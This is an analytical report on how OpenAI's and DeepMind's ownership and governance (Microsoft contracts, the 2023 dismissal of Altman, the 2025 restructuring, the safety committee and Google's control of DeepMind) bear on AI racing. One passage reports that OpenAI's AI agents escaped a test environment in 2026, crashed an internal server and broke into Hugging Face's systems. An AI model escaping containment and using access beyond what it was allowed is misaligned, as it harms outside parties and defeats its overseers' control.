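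After October 2025 OpenAI could buy computing elsewhere, but it had promised to buy $250 billion worth from Microsoft. The companies did not publish a schedule. If OpenAI spread the purchases evenly over seven years, it would owe about $36 billion a year, compared with revenue of just over $20 billion in 2025. A lab that owes this much needs revenue from its new models quickly, even if no investor is pressing it.

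### Did the nonprofit keep the final say?

OpenAI's executives have maintained that the company remained independent. The 2018 term sheet for investors stated that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the OpenAI Foundation, testified that the mission was "still front-and-center" and that access to more investors made OpenAI more likely to achieve it. Nadella testified that he had always understood that the nonprofit approved the for-profit company in order to pursue the nonprofit's mission. On this view, OpenAI sold a share of its revenue and a licence to its models but kept control of its important decisions.

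One view is that OpenAI depended so heavily on Microsoft that it had little room to make its own decisions. Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI. The 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, and Nadella acknowledged that they would make up a tenth of OpenAI's engineers. Microsoft also had leverage that no contract gave it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff "changed the calculus" for the board.

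The legal documents support the first view, and OpenAI's behaviour when it needed money supports the second. Both views can be right, because a board can have the right to refuse a release but be unable to afford to use it. The nonprofit was also poorly equipped to use its rights. In 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property into the for-profit company. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Its directors would have had to rely on the company's staff to tell them whether a model was safe to release.

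OpenAI won better terms from Microsoft once other companies were willing to supply it with computing and capital. Six days after the October 2025 restructuring, it signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft objected to the accompanying cloud arrangements but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI offer its products on any cloud. It also capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, reportedly at $38 billion, a total OpenAI would reach after earning $190 billion at the 20% rate.

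This pattern fits the capital explanation of racing better than the profit explanation. OpenAI's bargaining position improved as it gained more sources of money, while its nonprofit kept formal control. But the new suppliers did not make it easier for the nonprofit to choose a slower pace. Under the Amazon deal, OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips, in addition to what it had already promised to buy from Microsoft.

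## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit could use its control: the 2023 dismissal and the 2025 restructuring

The published terms of Microsoft's contracts left OpenAI's nonprofit board free to choose who ran the company. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. A year later OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it then had to abandon the plan.

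### What the board could do in law

The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors in the capped-profit company had no vote. In May 2023 Altman presented this structure to Congress as a strength. According to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), he testified that the nonprofit fully controlled the company, that independent directors held no equity in it, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

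The board had the power to dismiss its chief executive. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, called selecting and evaluating the chief executive a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. He said a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though it did not think Altman's conduct had required them to remove him.

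The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, which gave them a majority.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors dismissed Altman on a video call around midday on Friday and announced the decision soon afterwards. The only reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

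By Saturday employees and investors wanted a fuller explanation, but the directors did not provide one. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who had supported his return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

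On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever also signed the letter, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

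The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Employee equity

Employees had a lot of money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion in an earlier deal. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so employees depended on sales like this to cash out. The buyers were unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. They completed the purchase in early 2024, after Altman had returned.

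Microsoft's offer meant that employees risked little by threatening to leave OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, promised to match their pay. If the directors gave in, employees could sell their shares, and if not, they could take well-paid jobs at Microsoft. If they left, the directors would have been running a company with almost no staff. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's models, so the same researchers could probably have continued much of the same work at a company not controlled by a nonprofit. Directors who wanted more caution therefore had little to gain from letting the staff go.

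Money was not the only motive. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Altman's return had seemed the best way to stop the company from disintegrating. An employee with no shares might have thought the same. The letter cannot show whether employees with equity pushed harder than those without it, because nearly everyone signed and equity was a normal part of pay at OpenAI.

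### Candour and speed

Most of the evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman for misleading them, which makes the episode much weaker evidence about racing than if they had dismissed him for moving too fast. Their announcement mentioned only candour. Shear, whom they had just hired, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale reported in March 2024 that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale was working for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings, but they match what Lightcap and Shear had written at the time.

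Testimony in Musk's lawsuit was also mainly about honesty. In a deposition, McCauley accused Altman of fostering a "culture of lying and culture of deceit".

But some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews, which do bear on speed. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. In another incident, which NeuronFeed lists among the concerns behind the dismissal, Microsoft offered GPT-4 to people in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell thought GPT-4 itself posed little risk, but argued that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

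Toner had criticised the pace of releases more directly in a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and suggested that the launch of ChatGPT had led other companies to cut corners. Altman objected to the paper, and Toner later said he had misled other directors to try to push her off the board. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

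Directors can delay a release only if they hear about it beforehand and can trust what the chief executive tells them about its testing. The board's complaint about Altman's candour was therefore partly a complaint that it could not control OpenAI's pace even if it wanted to. But there is no sign that the directors ordered a slower release and Altman refused. If he had told them everything, they might have let OpenAI move just as fast.

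### What the crisis can tell us about nonprofit control

The crisis is good evidence that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive can have little effect when the staff can move together to a richer company. But these directors explained almost nothing, had no successor whom the employees would accept, and acted just before a large share sale, so the crisis is poor evidence that a nonprofit board must always lose. They might have kept more support if they had published evidence and chosen a better time.

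An ordinary company's board could have faced the same walkout, but its investors would normally have had a say in choosing it and might have backed it against the staff. OpenAI's nonprofit form deliberately gave investors no such say, which protected the directors from being voted out but also left them without allies among the investors. When the employees revolted, the largest investor offered to hire them.

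The crisis did not test smaller uses of control either. Employees who would leave over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a two-month delay to a model. The dismissal may also have added competitors to the race, and in the Armstrong model, an extra team makes a race more dangerous. Sutskever and Murati later left to found their own AI companies, although both might have left anyway. Gioino notes that neither company has mission guardians.

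### The plan to end nonprofit control

In the autumn of 2024, news came out that OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation no longer controlled by the nonprofit. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October. Delaware law has her represent the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's were all of humanity, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. She hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

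Under the plan OpenAI published in December, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a rich minority shareholder with no special say over AI.

In an April 2025 open letter from Not For Private Gain, a group of legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. They argued that no sum of money could make up for the charity's loss of control, because the charity existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity and control over a leading lab was its best means of doing so. They also pointed out that an attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission. At an ordinary PBC, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit,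 and they have a financial reason to want more profit. Former employees made a similar case in Musk's lawsuit, in a brief filed through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and described in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025, announcing that it would still create a PBC but that the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. Lawfare pointed out that even the new plan depended on how the attorneys general read OpenAI's articles of incorporation. The objectors were only partly satisfied, since the Not For Private Gain follow-up letter warned that the PBC's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission.

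The nonprofit's board had been willing to give up control in December. Public officials appear to have preserved that control, and they could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity. If so, the most lasting effect of founding OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 was that two state governments had a say in what it became.

### What the Foundation controls now

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table, based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, shows the outcome alongside the old structure and the abandoned plan.

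| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | None beyond its votes as a shareholder | Appoints the directors and can block actions on safety and security |
| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | At best, balanced against profit | Ahead of profit on safety and security, balanced against it elsewhere |
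| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or roughly 9–19% | About 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond the powers above |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the holder of these shares may appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares.

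Investors did gain one power over the board. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of them in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. If the Foundation sold its ordinary stake, it could still appoint directors, as Bracy observed, but investors could remove them much more easily.

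Fried and Reiter report that the Foundation appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A director on both boards is supposed to supervise the company as a charity trustee while also helping to run it. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties, which seems a weak remedy for such a large overlap.

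They also required more separation between the two boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to seat at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including Kolter. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Not For Private Gain complained in September that the two had joined both boards and that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

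Paul Christiano also joined the Foundation's board that month. He is an AI safety researcher who helped develop a central training method for language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. On joining, he wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Сизов's (2026) report for a Ukrainian news site, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. His appointment would meet Delaware's condition if he stays off the company's board.

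The other conditions are mostly about supervision. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Its senior members must be available to meet California officials every quarter. Bonta's office can act on what it learns and, according to Bracy, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

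### What replaced the profit caps

The restructuring ended the caps on investors' returns. In exchange, the nonprofit received a much larger ordinary stake, which is worth more to it than the old arrangement if OpenAI does fairly well and less if OpenAI does spectacularly well.

The 2023 terms limited the nonprofit to about $6 billion of the first $275 billion OpenAI paid its owners and gave it everything beyond that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would receive at most $6 billion under those terms, compared with $52 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive about $731 billion, compared with $260 billion. The two arrangements would give the nonprofit the same amount at a total of about $363 billion. This rough comparison leaves out investors who arrived after 2023, the yearly increases in Microsoft's cap and any later dilution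 of the Foundation's stake.

It also leaves out a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would imply a value of roughly $5 trillion. According to EconoTimes' figures, the Foundation's share rights were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. This concern is reasonable because the warrant has a deadline. But the old terms weren't neutral either, because the nonprofit gained almost nothing until OpenAI had paid out an enormous sum. The new stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in ordinary commercial growth that the nonprofit barely had before.

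### Whether a PBC protects the mission or the profit

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), summarised on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI has used the public benefit corporation (PBC) form backwards. Delaware designed the form for profit-seeking companies that want to add a public purpose, and the law protects their directors if they give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with the purpose and added profit, so in Muchin Goldblatt's view the same law now protects directors who give up some of the mission for money.

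Suppose OpenAI's directors move researchers from long-term safety work to a product that will earn $1 billion. In a nonprofit, they would have to defend the decision as good for the mission, perhaps because the money would pay for later research. In a public benefit corporation, they can also say that they gave shareholders' interests some weight, as they are legally expected to. Muchin Goldblatt adds that nobody can easily show they struck the wrong balance, because "benefiting humanity" provides no benchmark. Delaware law also lets companies shield directors from damages for careless decisions, and he thinks this protects the decisions a mission-led company most needs to police.

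The argument is weaker for safety decisions, because California's conditions forbid the directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on "safety and security issues". How much that helps depends on what the phrase covers, which OpenAI has not publicly explained. Blocking a dangerous model clearly falls within it. But the decisions that determine how hard a lab races, such as doubling the computing power for the next training run or bringing a launch forward because a rival has announced one, could count as either safety or business.

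Muchin Goldblatt does not think a better statute would solve the problem. He compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic visibly resisted and OpenAI did not, even though OpenAI had the more elaborate governance. He attributes the difference to leaders' conviction. This fits the view that leaders matter more than ownership form, though one dispute involving two companies is a small sample.

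CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) is harsher and calls hybrids like OpenAI "governance theatre". Its evidence includes a November 2017 note in which Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they became a for-profit three months later. The note shows that he had doubts about the nonprofit form, but not whether the safeguards that two states imposed eight years later will work.

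OpenAI argues that its mission needs more money than a charity can raise. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to fund safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He denied stealing a charity and said that years of hard work had created an "extremely large charity", Fortune (2026) reports. The donation figures support his claim about the need for capital, but they do not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control, and investors kept offering OpenAI money after the May 2025 reversal. The cap on investors' returns seems to have been the bigger obstacle. Not For Private Gain cites reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the cap.

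### Has the safety committee ever delayed a release?

The Safety and Security Committee holds the Foundation's most direct power over racing. Altman was a member when OpenAI (2024) set it up. He left that September, when Kolter became chair and OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay releases. Management still decides first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees their decisions. California's conditions confirm that the committee can halt a release even when the framework would allow it.

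In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever done so, citing confidentiality. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) also quotes him as saying that it could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". Six months later he testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that at other times its requests for more information had held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

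The committee has therefore delayed releases more than once. This is the best evidence that the nonprofit's control can slow OpenAI down in ordinary circumstances, where no one's job or shares are at risk. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted, and delays of a week would be much weaker evidence than delays of six months. The committee may also have asked only for what management was already willing to do.

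OpenAI's publicly known delays look like management decisions. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model with publicly downloadable weights, saying the team needed more time for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

A larger slowdown followed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the earlier warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but decided they did not need to stop the tests. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

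On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September.

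The pause was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, and it came less than a year after the company had removed the limit on investors' profits. This counts against a simple version of the profit explanation, in which removing the limit should have made OpenAI less willing to wait. But OpenAI had just suffered a serious and embarrassing failure, and its own framework required it to act. It did not mention the safety committee when it announced the pause, so the episode provides little evidence about nonprofit control.

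The committee may also lack the means to find problems on its own. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own staff, the committee would have to rely on the company for information, much as the 2023 board did.

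### The planned share offering

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed with the US securities regulator for a public share offering. It expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion. OpenAI said it had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described a 2027 listing as possible.

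A stock market listing would let employees sell shares without waiting for OpenAI to arrange a buyer, so they would have less reason to act together to save a particular sale. But they and every other shareholder would also see the price fall within minutes of any announcement that the Foundation had stopped a model.

Bracy's coalition of nonprofits has asked the regulator to make OpenAI disclose these risks, and to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does. Bracy argues that no charity of this kind has ever taken a company it controls public. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if investors would not pay a reasonable price because of the structure. Under that agreement, the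 Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to losing its sole right to appoint the directors.

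## DeepMind's failed negotiations for independence from Google

OpenAI's founders started with a charity, and two state governments later helped preserve the charity's control of the company. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, had to ask Google to give up part of what it had already bought. Google refused, so DeepMind kept the same owner while its rivals changed.

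Most accounts of the talks come from people who took part in them. Parmy Olson reported the end of the negotiations in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, within weeks of it happening. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), was written after the outcome was known. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also spoke to rivals, business partners and an estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. Hassabis went on to run Google's main AI effort and might prefer to remember having fought hard against Google's control. DeepMind's company accounts are less likely to be distorted by hindsight, since its directors signed them at the time, but they mostly cover money.

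### The 2014 sale and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, puts the price at $600 million, while Smith, on the technology site Sifted, puts it at $400 million. According to Hodson, DeepMind had plenty of cash at the time, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. But he wanted Google's money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that he thought would let him have both without losing control. Like OpenAI five years later, DeepMind apparently took a richer company's money to go faster, when it could have carried on more slowly.

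Before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and that DeepMind had solid legal backing to keep that control. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Five years after the sale, the companies had still not published the members' names, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

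Even on this favourable account, the contract gave the founders much less than independence. Like the AGI clause in Microsoft's first contract with OpenAI, it applied only to AGI, which nobody had built. In the meantime, Google owned DeepMind's shares and funded its work.

The founders' oversight plans ran into trouble early. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, then backed OpenAI, which its founders meant as a counterweight to Google. *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, quotes a passage in which Hassabis is angry that the two had used what they heard at the meeting "to double-cross him". He had hoped to unite the best AI developers in a single team, which would have had no one to race against.

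Olson reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council would oversee DeepMind's work from then on, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Most of the council's members were senior Google executives, whereas DeepMind's founders had negotiated for a board on which they all sat. Olson's report did not mention what had become of the Ethics Board by 2021.

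### What the founders proposed

Changing DeepMind's ownership form would have given its founders rights before AGI as well as after. The proposals Mallaby recounts became more radical over time.

The mildest option was to make DeepMind a separate company under Alphabet, the parent company that Google's leaders created in 2015. This would have moved DeepMind further from the managers of search and advertising, but Alphabet would still have held all the shares, so it could have collected any profit and replaced any director. Separation might also have increased the pressure to earn money. Hodson notes that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was already paying attention to unprofitable subsidiaries, and that Alphabet had paused one of them, an internet provider, because it would take decades to pay off.

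The founders also proposed a nine-member board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If each company's directors voted together, Alphabet would have needed two of the three outsiders to force through a release, and the founders would have needed as many to block one. Any profit would still have belonged to Alphabet. The arrangement would have been fragile, because English company law lets shareholders remove directors by a simple majority. To make the balance last, Alphabet would have had to give up some of its shareholder votes, and the two sides would have had to agree on who would choose the outsiders' successors.

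The "global interest company" went much further. It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. DeepMind would have had no shares and paid no dividends, so Alphabet would have lost its residual claim and its shareholder votes. According to Olson, the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Alphabet could still have bought DeepMind's technology under a contract, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, but it would have had to negotiate for technology it already owned.

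Because the new company would have no shares to sell, the founders planned to raise $5 billion in outside pledges. Hoffman was to provide $1 billion, although Hassabis had felt betrayed by him over OpenAI. The pledges would also have made a threat to leave more believable. Google owned DeepMind, so the founders could have taken only themselves and any employees who followed, but that was still a serious threat. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have had them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple.

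OpenAI's staff used the same kind of threat in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman. DeepMind's founders had more to lose by leaving. They would receive their full payment from the sale only if they stayed long enough, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the date back by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. Hodson doubts that money kept Hassabis there, since he seemed to care about it only as a means to his life's work.

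In 2018 the founders presented their case to Alphabet's board. That November Google announced a new health division, and five days later the news came that it would absorb DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had built. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that Google would never link patients' data to its own accounts or services. Many people thought he had broken his word, although DeepMind said the contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent.

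DeepMind Health had a panel of outside reviewers who could speak freely but had no power to stop the merger. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because he worried that the panel existed only for appearances. According to several people familiar with the exchange, Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. If the story is right, Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who wanted strong outside directors to restrain Google, opposed giving outsiders similar power over his own division.

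The talks lasted until April 2021, when DeepMind told its staff they were over. According to Olson's report, Google had responded that a nonprofit legal structure made no sense given how much Google had spent on DeepMind.

### How much DeepMind depended on Google

The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from BNN Bloomberg and Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. The later ones come from the annual reports DeepMind filed in Britain.

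| Year | Income | Profit or loss | Money between DeepMind and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million loss | |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss | DeepMind owes its owner £883 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss | Google waives a £1.1 billion loan |
| 2021 | £1,365 million | £102 million profit | |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £61 million profit | |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million profit | DeepMind pays a £175 million dividend |
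| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million profit | |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of these years, and Google wrote off a debt nearly as large. Hodson puts the 2017 loss slightly lower, at £282 million, and notes that DeepMind spent £200 million on staff that year, almost four times what it billed Alphabet companies.

DeepMind's later profits came from other Alphabet companies, so they do not show that it could support itself. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that all of its income came from these companies, which DeepMind charged for research at cost plus a margin. Income exceeded administrative expenses by about 19% in 2024, up from about 10% in 2023, and no outside customer paid for the margin in either year. The 2023 dividend returned some of the money to Alphabet.

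The same report shows that the company would have had few resources of its own if it had become independent. At the end of 2024 it owned £176,000 of tangible assets. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of less than one megawatt, so the computers that train its models must be on another company's books. Other Alphabet companies employed its entire workforce. Neither of its two directors was a founder, and they relied on a written assurance that Google would support the company for at least twelve more months. These accounts cover only the British company, not all of Google DeepMind, but that is the company the founders had wanted to make independent.

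DeepMind was probably easier to separate from Google in 2018, when it reported staff costs of £398 million, but it already needed a promise of another year's support to stay solvent.

Google's stated reason for refusing is incomplete. The higher estimate of the purchase price and the waived loan total roughly $2.1 billion. If the $5 billion in pledges was real, outsiders could have repaid Google in full and had nearly $3 billion left for research. Past spending alone would not have stopped Google from accepting such an offer. Google probably expected DeepMind's future work to be worth far more than it had paid, and did not want another company to get it. Its executives had repeatedly said that the company's future lay in AI, and if DeepMind had become a global interest company, Google would have had only contractual rights to its work.

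### The merger after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind would merge with the Brain team, Google's other main AI research group, into a single unit under Hassabis. It said the change would "accelerate our progress in AI" and help it develop more capable systems safely and responsibly.

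DeepMind also changed how it described its purpose. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), covering 2022, gave the mission as to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The next year's report (2024) said the mission was to build AI responsibly to "improve billions of people's lives", and described the company's business as developing AI systems instead of researching machine learning. The change is consistent with a move from science towards products, but the directors who signed both reports did not run the research.

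DeepMind lost more of its independence on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman and nobody replaced him. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also oversees Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, while Hassabis keeps AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI and will spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a statement calling for "absolute intention and velocity".

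Google had fallen behind again by then. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes three missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Three engineers told Nolan that the reshuffle shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. That is possible, but DeepMind's head reports to Pichai, who can decide how much autonomy it has. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases, so the new titles partly reflected a change that had already happened.

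### Same owner, new rivals

Alphabet or Google owned all of DeepMind before and after ChatGPT, so a change in ownership cannot explain why DeepMind behaved differently afterwards.

For most of its first nine years under Google, DeepMind worked on board games, protein structures and eye scans. Google did ask for something in return, and DeepMind used its research to extend the battery life of Android phones and cut the energy used to cool data centres. But Hassabis could turn down opportunities. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, he declined OpenAI's offer of a joint venture in advanced AI. He also gave little priority to a project to apply AI to financial trading. A company that raced for profit whenever it could would probably have pursued at least one of these.

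By 2026 an engineer was telling Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". Google had also dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, and had agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks. Google, not DeepMind, had made the pledge, but many of DeepMind's engineers had relied on it, and some in London tried to form a union in response. It is unclear whether competition caused Google to drop the pledge. The missed deadlines are poor evidence of caution, since the engineers blamed them on a failure to prioritize coding.

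Publication is of limited use as a comparison because a lab may keep its methods secret for reasons other than fear of its rivals. DeepMind's researchers were already complaining in 2019 that they needed layers of approval to submit a paper, and DeepMind's reason then was that it did not want to frighten the public about AGI. Secrecy at DeepMind therefore began before ChatGPT, and any increase afterwards would need its own explanation.

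Overall, the timing favours rivalry as the reason DeepMind began to race. Alphabet had a full claim to DeepMind's profits from the beginning, but for years that claim did not make DeepMind hurry. This counts against the idea that a claim to profit is enough to start a race.

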